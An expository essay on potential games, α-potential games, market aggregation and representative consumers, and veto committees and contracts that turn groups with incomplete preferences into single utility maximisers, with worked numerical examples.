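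*Designing Games for Distributed Optimization* (Li and Marden, 2013) uses a changing situation to make up for what agents cannot observe. Each agent chooses a number, and the aim is to minimise a common cost that depends on all the numbers, although each agent can communicate only with its neighbours. The situation includes every agent's estimates of all the numbers. When an agent acts, it changes its own number and passes part of its estimates to its neighbours. Individual estimates may be wrong, but these exchanges keep the average estimate of each number equal to its true value. Each agent's own cost depends only on its neighbourhood, yet the agents' numbers minimise the common cost at every equilibrium, provided that the common cost is smooth and convex and the network meets mild conditions.

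### A potential in every situation, but none overall

The agents in Marden's games consider only the current round. Agents who look ahead care about the whole series of payoffs, usually multiplying a payoff's value by a discount factor γ below 1 for each round of delay. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) defines a potential for such agents. Each agent observes the current situation and follows a policy, which gives an action or a lottery over actions for every situation. A joint state is a list of policies, one for each agent. When one agent changes its policy, the potential must change by exactly as much as that agent's expected discounted total payoff, whatever the starting situation.

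A game can have a potential in every situation and still have none as a whole. Leonardos and colleagues give an example with two situations. In one, agent A gets 2 and agent B gets nothing, whatever they do. In the other, B gets 2 and A gets nothing. Since no action affects the current payoffs, a constant function is an exact potential in each situation. But the situation stays the same if the agents choose the same action and changes if they choose different ones. In the situation where A gets 2, A therefore wants to match B's action, and B wants to differ. This is matching pennies over which situation comes next, and it has no equilibrium without randomising. Every Markov potential game has an equilibrium without randomising, so this game has no potential.

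The potential can also disappear when agents want the same situation to continue. The next game is based on another example from the same paper and uses simple numbers.

| One round | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

This game passes the four-move test when the agents play it once. Starting from (A, A), with the row agent moving first, the movers' gains are −2, 2, −1 and 1, which sum to zero. Now suppose the agents play again after (A, A) but stop after any other result. If γ is ½, choosing A every time is worth 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 to the row agent and 2 to the column agent. The gains around the loop become −4, 2, −1 and 2. They sum to −1, so the game no longer has an exact potential.

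In a single round, the part of an agent's payoff that depends only on the other agent's choice doesn't affect the agent's own decisions. But in the longer game, the agent's own choice helps determine how many rounds it collects that part. The longer game still has an ordinal potential, because both agents still want to match. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) finds that a multi-stage prisoner's dilemma is also not a Markov potential game, even though it has the same payoff table as the one-shot game.

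The reverse can also happen. In a third example from Leonardos and colleagues, two agents play a game of pure conflict, and in the next round each receives what the other got, scaled up to offset the discounting. Both get the same total over the two rounds, so the conflict disappears. The agents then play a game that has a potential, and the whole sequence has one too.

If every situation has a potential, the whole game also has one if the agents' actions do not affect which situation comes next, or if all agents receive the same payoff as one another in every situation. A game with a potential closely resembles a single decision maker's problem. If all the agents repeatedly take small steps at the same time, each in the direction that most improves its own total payoff, the result is the same as if one agent were climbing the potential in small steps. The agents come within ε of an equilibrium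 in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε².

### Almost a potential

According to *BSDE Approach for α-Potential Stochastic Differential Games* (2025), most games in which the situation changes are not Markov potential games. Recent work therefore uses α-potential games, where an agent's gain from changing its own policy can differ from the change in a common function Φ by an error of at most α. When the agents' policies maximize Φ, no agent can gain more than α by changing its own policy.

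Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) proved in *Markov α-Potential Games* that every game with finitely many agents, situations and actions has such a function for some α. The result is more informative when α is smaller. In matching pennies, the gains around the circle sum to 8, so any function must miss at least one of the four gains by 2 or more. A constant function misses none by more than 2, but it guarantees only that no agent can gain more than 2, which is true in every state. In the game above that continues after (A, A), the gains sum to −1, so if the agents don't randomise, a function can come within ¼ of every gain.

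Guo, Li and colleagues give an upper limit on α for congestion games in which using the resources changes the situation. The limit grows with the number of situations and resources but shrinks as the number of agents grows, because each agent then accounts for a smaller share of the traffic and has less influence over what happens next.

Large societies do not always come close to having a potential. Guo, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Limit Theory for N-Player α-Potential Games*, study what happens as the number of agents goes to infinity and each responds to the distribution of the others' states and choices. The highest attainable value of each game's common function, divided by the number of agents, approaches that of a single planner's problem. The error α disappears exactly when the limiting game meets the standard conditions for having a potential. In one of their examples, the finite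 games have no exact potential but the limit has one. In other cases, an error remains however many agents there are.

The agents only need to maximize Φ approximately. *An α-Potential Game Approach to N-Player Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (2026) shows that if they come within ε of its maximum value, none can gain more than α + ε by deviating. *An α-potential linear approximation for LQ differential games* (2026) uses a nearby potential as a shortcut for calculating equilibria and does not try to find the smallest α.

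### When agents share a limit

We have assumed so far that each agent can use any of its strategies, whatever the others do. The earlier cake example, where two claims together could not exceed the whole cake, showed that the composite relation can fail without this assumption. Potentials are also less useful without it.

Suppose two farms take x and y units of water from a well that supplies at most 4. Their utilities are 8x − x² and 8y − y², so each farm does best with 4 units. Each farm's utility depends only on its own water, so the sum of the two utilities is an exact potential.

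| Water for each farm | Potential |
|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 16 |
| (3, 1) | 22 |
| (2, 2) | 24 |
| (1, 3) | 22 |
| (0, 4) | 16 |

A single decision maker with this function would choose (2, 2). But every division of all 4 units is an equilibrium, because neither farm wants less water and neither can take more. To get from (4, 0) to (2, 2) one farm at a time, the first farm would have to give up 2 units, lowering the potential from 16 to 12, before the second could take them and raise it to 24. The potential has a single peak and rises all the way along the straight line from (4, 0) to (2, 2), but both farms would have to change at once to follow that line. Without the shared limit, farms that adjusted one at a time would reach the peak.

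If the farms had to use exactly 4 units in total, neither could move alone. Every division would be an equilibrium, the improvement relation would rank no division above another, and every function would be an exact potential. More generally, a limit can divide the states into groups with no route of single moves between them. Because we built potentials by adding up gains along such routes, we could then add a different constant to the potential in each group, so differences in potential between groups would be arbitrary.

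The four-move test can also fail. Its proof swaps the order of two agents' moves, but the new order may pass through a forbidden state. For example, suppose draws are forbidden in the version of rock-paper-scissors with costly draws. A loop of four moves would need two strategies for each agent, with none in common. There are only three strategies, so no such loop exists and the game passes the test. But the six remaining states form a cycle in which each mover gains 1, so the game has no potential.

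An equilibrium may still exist under a shared limit. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) proves this for games where the agents' utilities and the functions that define the limits are concave in each agent's own choice, and gives an algorithm that finds an equilibrium.

A price can select one of the well's many equilibria. If water costs 4 per unit, the first farm maximises 8x − x² − 4x and takes 2 units, as does the second. The limit then holds without anyone enforcing it, and the farms reach the single decision maker's choice. Zhu's *A Lagrangian Approach to Constrained Potential Games* uses Lagrange multipliers, which act as such prices, to connect potential games under shared limits with central optimisation.

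But whoever sets the price at 4 has to know how much both farms want. *Designing games to handle coupled constraints* examines whether one can choose agents' utility functions so that every equilibrium both respects a shared limit and achieves a common objective. It reports that this approach is unsuitable in a standard game but can succeed once the game includes an extra state variable.

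## When does a market behave like a single consumer?

At a price of 4 per unit of water, the two farms divided the well as a single decision maker would have. In a market, prices coordinate many people's use of many goods. Each consumer starts with some goods or money and buys the bundle they like best among those they can afford. The market is in equilibrium when total demand for each good equals its supply. Consumers take prices as given, which is reasonable if nobody trades enough to change them.

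In a market, the joint state is an allocation, a list of who has what. One can ask whether the market has a preference over allocations or, as a weaker condition, only over totals. A preference over totals ranks the combined amounts that everyone buys and ignores who gets what. A representative consumer is an imagined buyer who has such a preference and would always buy exactly what the whole market buys.

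### Weights that come from wealth

In 1960 the economist Takashi Negishi proved that a market equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of the consumers' utilities,

λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ,

over all the allocations that the available goods allow. The proof assumes that utilities are concave, which means roughly that extra goods add less and less.

Consumer i's weight is λᵢ = 1/μᵢ, where μᵢ is the utility that i would get from one more dollar. At i's best affordable bundle, a little more of any good that i buys adds μᵢ times its price to i's utility, since otherwise i would do better to spend the money differently. Multiplying by λᵢ cancels μᵢ, so a little more of a good adds exactly its price to the weighted sum, whoever receives it. Small transfers between people therefore cannot raise the sum, and with concave utilities large ones cannot either. A rich consumer usually gains little utility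 from another dollar and so has a large weight.

Suppose there are 12 apples and 12 loaves of bread, and two consumers with the utilities

- Ann: ⅔ ln(apples) + ⅓ ln(loaves)
- Ben: ⅓ ln(apples) + ⅔ ln(loaves)

Ann then always spends two-thirds of her wealth on apples, and Ben spends one-third of his. The table shows the equilibrium for two ways of dividing the goods before trade.

| Before trade | Price of an apple | Ann ends with | Ben ends with | Weights |
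|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann has 12 apples, Ben 12 loaves | 1 loaf | 8 apples, 4 loaves | 4 apples, 8 loaves | 1 to 1 |
| Ann has 12 apples and 3 loaves, Ben 9 loaves | 1.25 loaves | 9.6 apples, 6 loaves | 2.4 apples, 6 loaves | 2 to 1 |

The goods and the tastes are the same in both rows, but giving Ann three of Ben's loaves doubles her weight relative to his. Suppose we kept the weights equal after the gift. The sum would still be highest at the allocation in the top row, where an apple costs one loaf. Ann's bundle would cost 12 loaves, but her possessions would be worth 15, leaving her 3 loaves' worth to spend. Her weight must therefore rise until the cost of her bundle matches her wealth. Negishi used a fixed-point theorem to prove that some set of weights balances everyone's budget at once.

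Unlike a potential, Negishi's function changes with the endowments, and we can find its weights only by solving for the equilibrium. These weights also differ from the fixed weights in Harsanyi's theory of social welfare, which we discuss in the next section.

### A rule without a ranking

*Competitive Market Mechanisms as Social Choice Procedures* (Hammond, 2004) treats the market as a social choice rule, meaning a method of choosing an allocation based on people's preferences. Early social choice theorists looked for rules that maximise a complete and transitive ranking. Hammond describes the market as a prominent example of a rule that does not maximise any relation, even an incomplete or intransitive one.

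The example of Ann and Ben shows part of the difficulty. The same allocations are possible in both rows of the table, and each person ranks them the same way in both, yet the market reaches a different allocation in each row. No single relation that depends only on who ends up with what can have the market's allocation as its only maximal state in both rows.

A relation could have both at the top along with many others. The unanimity relation does, because a market equilibrium is efficient under standard assumptions, meaning that no other possible allocation would make someone better off and nobody worse off. A market therefore avoids outcomes like the one in the prisoner's dilemma. But giving Ann all the apples and all the bread is efficient too. Hammond notes that with suitable transfers of wealth before trade, a market can reach almost any efficient allocation. Which one it reaches therefore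 depends largely on who owns the goods at the start. Under some technical conditions, efficiency alone determines the allocation if there is only one consumer, or if all the consumers are identical and receive identical bundles.

### One shopper for two people

A market's total purchases, like its allocations, can change when a single consumer's choices would not. In a simpler example, one consumer buys only apples, the other buys only bread, and an apple and a loaf each cost $1. If the apple buyer has $60 and the bread buyer has $40, they buy 60 apples and 40 loaves. If $10 moves from the apple buyer to the bread buyer, they buy 50 of each. Prices and total income have not changed, so a single consumer with $100 would have had no reason to buy anything different.

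While the incomes stay at $60 and $40, however, a single consumer can match the pair's combined spending exactly. Whatever the prices, 60% of the money goes on apples and 40% on bread. *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation* (Sandomirskiy and Ushchev, 2024) points out that someone with the utility function apples^0.6 × loaves^0.4 would spend $100 the same way. After the transfer, the exponents become 0.5 and 0.5, so the market still has a representative consumer, but one with different tastes.

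Eisenberg proved in 1961 that this works for any consumers with homothetic preferences, meaning that someone with twice the income buys twice as much of everything. The representative consumer's utility from a given total bundle is the maximum, over all ways of dividing the goods, of the product of the consumers' utilities, each raised to the power of that person's share of total income. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum, like Negishi's, with income shares as the weights.

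Sandomirskiy and Ushchev found a much simpler way to calculate the same consumer. Let Eₖ(p) be the least money that consumer k needs at prices p to reach one unit of utility, and βₖ that consumer's income share. Then

ln E(p) = β₁ ln E₁(p) + … + βₙ ln Eₙ(p),

where E belongs to the representative consumer. For the apple and bread buyers, E₁ is the price of an apple and E₂ the price of a loaf, so the average gives E = (apple price)^0.6 × (bread price)^0.4. This is the cost function of someone who always spends 60% on apples.

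### When it does not matter who has the money

Could one representative consumer, with one set of tastes, serve for every distribution of income? This requires that moving a dollar from one person to another never change total demand. Everyone must then spend an additional dollar in the same way, however rich they are. If we plot each person's purchases of a good against income, the curves must be straight lines with the same slope. In symbols, person i's demand for a good must have the form

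aᵢ(p) + b(p)yᵢ,

where yᵢ is i's income and b(p) is the same for everyone. Adding up the demands gives a total that depends on the incomes only through their sum. Economists usually call this Gorman's condition, after his papers of 1953 and 1961, although Chiappori and Ekeland (2011), in *New Developments in Aggregation Economics*, trace a version of it to Antonelli in 1886.

The two farms meet the condition if we measure their utilities in money and each can afford the water it wants. At a price of p, each farm buys (8 − p)/2 units and spends any additional income on other things, so total demand is 8 − p however rich either farm is. Consumers with identical homothetic preferences also meet the condition.

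The condition rules out the apple and bread buyers, since they would spend an extra dollar differently. It also rules out people with identical tastes who spend half of each dollar on food when poor and a tenth when rich. Chiappori and Ekeland report strong evidence against the condition from household spending data. Economists have relaxed it by letting total demand depend on both total income and an index of income inequality. This allows curved lines, but people's tastes must still be very similar.

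### Almost any total demand is possible

The discussion so far has assumed that incomes do not depend on prices. In a market where people earn their income by selling what they own, a price change also redistributes income, so a representative consumer may not exist even when all preferences are homothetic.

Ann again starts with 12 apples and Ben with 12 loaves, but each now eats the two foods in fixed proportions. Ann wants two apples with every loaf, and Ben wants two loaves with every apple. A loaf costs $1 throughout.

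| Price of an apple | Ann buys | Ben buys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 8 apples, 4 loaves | 4 apples, 8 loaves | 12 apples, 12 loaves |
| $2 | 9.6 apples, 4.8 loaves | 3 apples, 6 loaves | 12.6 apples, 10.8 loaves |

Ann owns all the apples and spends most of her money on apples. When apples double in price, she becomes richer, so total demand for them rises.

No single consumer with a strict preference between the two totals would buy like this. At the lower price, the pair has $24 and buys the first total, although the second would have cost only $23.40. At the higher price, the pair has $36 and buys the second, although it could have afforded the first. The equilibrium at $1 is also unstable. If the price rises slightly, demand for apples exceeds supply, which pushes the price up further.

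If Ann and Ben instead each received half of total income whatever the prices, together they would buy 11.7 apples and 12.6 loaves at the higher price. Those purchases would have cost $24.30 at the lower price, more than they had, so the inconsistency disappears, as Eisenberg's result guarantees.

The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem, proved in the early 1970s, shows how far such behaviour can go. It concerns excess demand (demand minus supply). Take any rule that assigns an excess demand for every good to each set of prices, provided that the rule meets three conditions:

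- It is continuous.
- Doubling all prices changes nothing.
- At every set of prices, the excess demands have a total value of zero, because people spend exactly what their possessions are worth.

Then some population of ordinary utility-maximising consumers has exactly this excess demand at all prices above a chosen minimum, however close to zero. Debreu's version needs only as many consumers as there are goods. Mantel proved in 1976 that the consumers can all have homothetic preferences. Chiappori and Ekeland explain that total demand must satisfy further conditions when there are fewer consumers than goods.

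Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, reports a result he obtained with Koch that the total can still follow any rule of this kind even if all consumers have the same preferences and almost the same income. The consumers' preferences in such cases are not homothetic, so small differences in income can matter a great deal.

The theorem is about possible populations, and real ones may be much better behaved. Differences between people can even help. Hildenbrand showed that if everyone has the same tastes and each higher income bracket contains fewer people than the one below, total demand for a good falls when its price rises, although an individual's may not. In an example of Grandmont's, very widely spread tastes make total demand regular even if the individuals maximise nothing and only stay within their budgets. Kirman adds that at the limit of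 this spread, total demand would be like that of one consumer who spends a fixed share of income on each good, so a market can behave like a rational consumer even when none of its members does.

### A stricter kind of representative

Many economic models use a representative agent without adding up anyone's demand. They assume that people have utility functions from some family, such as those with constant aversion to risk, and then analyse a single agent from the same family. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, ask when this is legitimate. Let V(x; a) be the utility that someone with characteristic a gets from x. They require weights λᵢ that add up to 1 and a characteristic ā such that

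λ₁V(x₁; a₁) + … + λₙV(xₙ; aₙ) = V(λ₁x₁ + … + λₙxₙ; ā)

for every way of giving x₁, …, xₙ to the agents. They prove that this holds only if V(x; a) = c·x + h(a). Utility must rise in a straight line with the amount consumed, at the same rate for everyone.

Suppose two agents with equal weights each get utility √x from x units of a good. If they hold 1 and 9 units, their average utility is 2. If each holds 5 units, it is about 2.24. The average holding is 5 in both cases, so no function of the average holding alone can give the average utility in both.

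The requirement is less strict when everyone shares the same x, as with a public park, but it still rules out most of the usual families of utility functions. Suppose two agents have constant relative risk aversion of 0.2 and 0.8. An equal mixture of their utilities has a relative risk aversion of 0.5 when the shared reward is 1 unit and about 0.24 when it is 100 units. The mixture is a valid utility function, but its relative risk aversion is not constant, as it is for both agents.

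Jackson and Yariv's theorem shows less about markets than the paper's title suggests. It requires the equation to hold for every division of the goods, including wasteful ones that no market would produce, and it requires the representative's utility function to come from the same family as the members'. Eisenberg's consumer doesn't have to meet either requirement. If everyone has the utility function √apples + √loaves, the theorem rules out a representative agent. But these consumers have identical homothetic preferences, so they meet Gorman's condition, and a single consumer reproduces their total demand for every distribution of income. The theorem is a strong objection to assuming that a group has the same kind of utility function as its members, but it does not show that no utility function fits a market's purchases.

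### A representative whom everyone would outvote

Kirman argues that even a representative consumer who buys exactly what the market buys at all prices may be a bad guide to policy. A policy that affects people differently can redistribute money among them, and the original representative then no longer matches the market. He cites a study by Kupiec and Sharpe of rules that make investors put up more of their own money when they borrow to buy shares. The rules constrained only some investors, so predictions of the rules' effect based on the original representative were wrong.

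The representative can also prefer one situation to another when every consumer it represents has the opposite preference. Kirman credits the first numerical example to Jerison in 1984. According to Chiappori and Ekeland, *The consistency of welfare judgments with a representative consumer* (Dow and Werlang, 1988) is among the works showing that a reform can raise the representative's utility and leave every consumer worse off.

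This seems impossible if the representative really does make the same choices as the group. The reason it can happen is that a dollar is worth different amounts to a person at different prices. Suppose prices change in two steps, with these effects on Ann and Ben, measured in dollars:

| | Ann | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| Second step | −2 | +1 | −1 |

The representative is affected only by the totals, so it loses at both steps. But suppose a dollar gives Ann three units of utility at the first step and one at the second, and the reverse for Ben. Ann then gains 3 units and loses 2, while Ben loses 2 and gains 3, so both end up better off. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, but Jerison's example shows that it can occur in a market that has a representative consumer.

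How often this happens is less clear. According to the abstract of *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*, the examples known at the time were "not robust". It cannot happen with homothetic preferences and fixed income shares, because Eisenberg's product rises whenever everyone's utility rises.

Even then, a milder disagreement is possible. In an example from Sandomirskiy and Ushchev, put here in terms of apples and bread, a reform raises the price of apples from $1 to $32 and lowers that of bread from $64 to $32. For a consumer who has $3 and always spends a third of it on apples and the rest on bread, the reform is as bad as losing $1.50 at the old prices. But the same total demand could come from one person who spends $1 only on apples and another who spends $2 only on bread. By the same measure, the apple buyer loses 97 cents and the bread buyer gains $2. The representative consumer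 therefore opposes the reform even though the members' gains exceed their losses by more than a dollar. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev prove that, on this measure, a representative's utility always gives the lowest estimate of the total gain compatible with the market's demand.

### Why economists keep using it

Economists treat a market as a single consumer partly for convenience. Zimper, an economist at the University of Pretoria, explains that one can find a market's equilibrium prices by finding the prices at which a single agent would choose not to trade, instead of solving every consumer's problem and then searching for prices that balance all their trades. Kirman gives another reason, which is that macroeconomists wanted models with one stable equilibrium. The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem shows that ordinary assumptions about individuals cannot guarantee this, so they assumed a single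 individual for the whole economy.

*A snippet on representative agents*, a 2009 blog post, defends the representative agent by arguing that adding manageable differences between people to the standard macroeconomic models is unlikely to change their predictions radically. If so, the representative agent is not the main reason such models fail. An, Chang and Kim (2008) give a reason to doubt this argument in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?* They built a model economy of differing households that could not fully insure themselves or freely adjust their working hours. A single household could explain that economy's total employment and consumption only if its utility function was not concave or changed over time. Economists often get the same odd result from American data.

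Kirman also points out that when a model with one agent doesn't fit the data, the theory of behaviour may be wrong, or the model may fail only because the economy has more than one agent. For example, total consumption in the United States varies less than a standard theory of saving predicts, but this puzzle disappears in a model by Clarida where people follow the theory but differ in age. Kirman concludes that economists should abandon the representative agent.

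A representative consumer is easier to justify in some applications. *Discrete-Choice Models and Representative Consumer Theory* (Dubé, Joo and Kim, 2022) derives one for a broad class of models in which each buyer regards the products as perfect substitutes, and argues that it is suitable for measuring the group's welfare. Such preferences are homothetic, so Eisenberg's formula applies. But the formula weights people by income, so the resulting welfare measure counts a rich buyer more than a poor one.

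### Wealth as a hidden state

Wentworth, in *Why Subagents?*, uses markets as his main example of a system that nobody can exploit but that has no utility function. He identifies the distribution of wealth as the hidden state. Trading makes some members of a market richer and others poorer, so two markets with different trading histories can reach the same prices but hold different goods, because different people have the money. The apple and bread buyers are a small example, since their total purchases depend on a division of income that can't be inferred from the prices.

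*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* makes the same point with a trader who holds 120,000 units of one good and 20,000 of another, and refuses to give up 10,000 of the second for 25,000 of the first. He would have accepted, with the same utility function, if he had held 200,000 units of the second good. An outsider therefore can't predict whether a market will accept a trade without knowing how much of each good each trader holds.

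One could split each state of the market into several, one for each distribution of wealth, as with the traveller's starting city. Wentworth argues that the market would still have no preference between distributions, because its members never spontaneously decide to redistribute their wealth.

A commenter on the essay reported searching the economics literature and finding no general proof that markets lack a utility function, only a proof that such a function could not take one restricted form. But the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem shows that some markets' total purchases fit no utility function. Under Gorman's condition, the distribution of wealth doesn't affect total demand, so Wentworth's hidden state doesn't either. For markets between these cases, the literature discussed here gives no simple test of whether past gains and losses will affect the market's behaviour.

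A group would buy like a single consumer if it redistributed income among its members after every price change so as to maximise one fixed function of their utilities. Samuelson described this case in 1956 with families in mind. If a couple did this, their purchases would not depend on which of them received a given benefit payment, but Chiappori and Ekeland report strong evidence that they do. Jerison (2023), in *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer*, adds that a market can buy like a single consumer even when its distribution of income is not optimal for any such function.

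A market has nobody to carry out these transfers, but its members might arrange something similar themselves. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and a co-author withdrew part of the earlier argument because it had let traders swap goods but not sign contracts. Traders who expect many opportunities can agree in advance to accept some changes they would otherwise refuse, if the whole package benefits them all. These contracts would fill in the market's missing preferences.

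## What changes if every move needs everyone's consent?

A contract needs the agreement of everyone who signs it. In the games so far, any agent who gained from a move could make it, even if it left others worse off. Suppose instead that every agent must consent to every move, including agents whose own choices don't change, and that several agents may change their choices together. The relevant ranking is then the unanimity relation, which places state t above state s if no agent is worse off in t and at least one is better off.

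In the prisoner's dilemma, the unanimity relation ranks (cooperate, cooperate), where each agent gets 6, above (defect, defect), where each gets 1. The improvement relation, under which each step has to benefit only one agent, ranks them in the opposite order. Its only maximal state is (defect, defect), while the other three states are the maximal states of the unanimity relation. Under unanimity, a society that starts with one defector, at payoffs of 9 and 0, stays there because every change would hurt the defector.

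Joint moves matter as much as consent. If the agents needed everyone's approval but could still move only one at a time, they would be stuck in whichever of the four states they started in. An agent who left (defect, defect) alone would be worse off, and every other move by a single agent would hurt one of the two.

The unanimity relation has no cycles, because every step raises the agents' total utility. In matching pennies the total is always zero, so requiring unanimity removes the cycle but also leaves no state ranked above any other.

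### A committee with vetoes

Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* works in the opposite direction, starting with a single system whose preferences have gaps and looking for a group of agents that could produce them. In its main example, the system will swap a plain pizza for one with pepperoni or one with mushrooms, and either of those for a pizza with both, but it never swaps pepperoni for mushrooms or the reverse. A committee of two would behave this way if one member cared only about pepperoni, the other only about mushrooms, and either could veto a swap.

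Such a committee exists for any preferences without cycles over finitely many states. Here, the system prefers b to a if a chain of acceptable swaps leads from a to b. The committee has one member for each complete ranking that agrees with all these preferences. If the system prefers b to a, every member approves the swap from a to b. If it has no preference between a and c, some member ranks a higher and another ranks c higher, so someone vetoes a swap in either direction.

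Far fewer members are usually enough. The smallest number that works is the order dimension of the preferences. It is 1 for a complete ranking and 2 for the pizzas above. With olives as a third topping, and a system that accepts a swap only if it adds toppings without removing any, the order dimension is 3. To block the swap from olives alone to mushrooms and pepperoni, some member must prefer the olives. The same is true of each other topping, and no member can defend two of them. Someone who defended both olives and mushrooms would have to rank

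olives > mushrooms and pepperoni > mushrooms > olives and pepperoni > olives,

which is a circle.

The members of such a committee need not correspond to real agents. The improvement relation of the prisoner's dilemma has no cycles, so a committee can represent it, and two members are enough. They disagree only about which lone defection is better. Both rank (defect, defect) above (cooperate, cooperate), while both real agents prefer the reverse. A commenter on Wentworth's essay objected similarly that people who speak of subagents usually mean real parts of the mind, and that gaps in someone's preferences don't show that such parts exist. Wentworth conjectured in reply that behaviour of this kind probably does come from real subagents, because evolution could rearrange a mind built from them without creating wasteful cycles, whereas most changes to other designs would create such cycles.

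An outsider cannot lead the committee through a series of swaps that ends with the original pizza and less money. Some member who cared about the money would end up worse off, and so would have vetoed one of the swaps. Matching pennies shows what happens without vetoes. Suppose an outsider controls the coins and charges 0.1 to turn one over. The loser always pays, because winning is worth 2 more than losing. After four moves the coins are back where they began, and each agent has paid 0.2. If both agents had to approve each move, the winner would veto the first one.

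### Turning down a sure gain

A committee that never takes a loss can still miss a gain. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell imagine that they must share a pizza and that each can veto a change of topping.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. If they have a mushroom pizza, someone might offer to swap it for anchovy and then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap, so they keep the mushroom. If they started with anchovy, David would veto the swap for pepperoni. As in the coordination game with a small improvement, one state is better than another and a third is unranked against both. Wentworth and Lorell call preferences with this pattern "strongly incomplete".

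Nate Soares persuaded Wentworth that such preferences are wasteful. In Soares's example, a market with two traders, Alice and Bob, receives two offers. One would take a pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms. The other would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. If they had accepted both, Alice would have gained two peppers and Bob would have broken even, and Alice could then have given Bob one of them. Soares expects competent traders to find an arrangement like this, because neither has a reason to settle for less.

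They may not even need to pay each other. Suppose Alice and Bob know that one of two offers is coming, with equal probability. Either Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, or the reverse. Each would veto the offer that costs them a dollar, but if they agree in advance to accept either one, each can expect to gain $499,999.50.

John and David can make a similar deal. John gives up his veto over going from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his over going from anchovy to pepperoni. Whether this suits both depends on how often each swap is offered. Suppose they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy on 20 evenings out of 100, and have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni on the other 80. If they always swapped, John would gain 140 units of utility in total, but David would lose 40.

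Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery. When they sign, a random draw decides whether David gives up his veto, and the right probability here is one in four. On average, this leads to 20 swaps of each kind, which leave the number of anchovy pizzas unchanged, turn 20 mushroom pizzas into pepperoni, and gain each person 20 units.

The contract also makes the pair's preferences consistent with a single utility function. If David loses the draw, they have the complete ranking sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. If he wins, pepperoni and anchovy remain unranked, but both are above mushroom and below sausage, so giving them the same utility causes no contradiction. Wentworth and Lorell argue more generally that members with strongly incomplete preferences can always gain from another contract, so they will keep making contracts until they act as a single utility maximiser.

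### Does the gain require a complete ranking?

Oddly, John and David think ahead when they sign the contract, but judge each later swap as though no other offer would follow. Elliott Thornley, who had proposed using gaps in an AI system's preferences to keep it willing to be shut down, objected that an agent that foresees the offers doesn't need to fill the gaps. It can treat the two swaps as one choice among three plans: keep the mushroom, stop at anchovy, or go on to pepperoni. It rules out keeping the mushroom because pepperoni is better, and may pick either of the other plans. This avoids the waste without ranking anchovy against pepperoni.

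An agent that can't foresee the offers doesn't know what it missed, so it has no reason to change. Wentworth and Lorell had partly anticipated this by suggesting that a far-sighted designer, or evolution, might shape a short-sighted agent. Thornley agreed that this could happen but said it depends on which offers are likely. Suppose an agent has to choose between A and B and has no preference between them. Half the time, choosing B would lead to something better than A, and half the time, choosing A would lead to something better than B. If the agent chooses A with probability p, it misses the improvement with probability ½p + ½(1 − p), which is ½ for every p, so committing it to A or to B would not help.

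This reply is persuasive for one agent with gaps in its preferences, but less so for a group. John and David would both approve the plan that ends in pepperoni, but once they have the anchovy, David would rather stop there. So even if they foresee every offer, they need something like the contract to bind him. That agreement has to cover this plan, but it need not rank all the toppings.

Some agreements are also hard to keep. Another commenter imagined John and David slowly dying on a desert island when a boat arrives with room for one. Tossing a coin for the seat gives each a better chance of surviving than staying, but the loser would have a strong reason to break the deal.

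### What the merged agent would maximise

If a group does act as one agent, a theorem of Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, limits what it can want. Suppose that each member ranks lotteries over a finite set of outcomes by expected utility, and that the group does too. Suppose also that whenever all the members are indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. Then the group's utility function must be

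u = c₀ + c₁u₁ + … + cₙuₙ

for some fixed numbers c₀, …, cₙ. The weights c₁, …, cₙ can all be zero or positive if the group also regards one lottery as at least as good as another whenever every member does.

*Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) gives a short proof. It treats each utility function as a vector with one number for each outcome. If the group's vector is not a combination of the members' vectors and the constant vector (1, …, 1), then it has a nonzero part, w, at right angles to all of them. The proof starts with a lottery that gives every outcome the same chance, and changes the chances by a small multiple of w. The chances still add up to 1 because w is at right angles to the constant vector, and no member's expected utility changes because w is at right angles to the members' vectors. But the group's expected utility does change, so the group prefers one lottery to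 the other while every member is indifferent, which contradicts the assumption.

With equal weights, John and David's utilities add up to 0 for cheese, 3 for mushroom, 4 for anchovy, 5 for pepperoni and 8 for sausage. Their contract can produce this complete ranking. If David's weight is three times John's, anchovy moves above pepperoni. If John's is three times David's, anchovy drops below mushroom. Pepperoni stays above mushroom for any positive weights because John and David agree on that order. The theorem does not determine the weights, which also depend on the units used to measure each person's utility. But unlike Negishi's weights in a market, they do not change with what each person owns.

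For the same reason, no sum with positive weights can rank (defect, defect) above (cooperate, cooperate), although the potential of the prisoner's dilemma does. The theorem also assumes that the group's preferences are already complete, and those of a committee with vetoes are not. It therefore doesn't prove that a group must become a single agent.

Richard Ngo doubts that members would want to merge into an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities. Suppose Alice and Bob both want a prize that only one can have. The merged agent gives it to the one with the larger weight, or is indifferent if the weights are equal. It values a coin toss at the average of the two outcomes, so it can never strictly prefer the toss to both of them, even if Alice and Bob would like it to value fairness.

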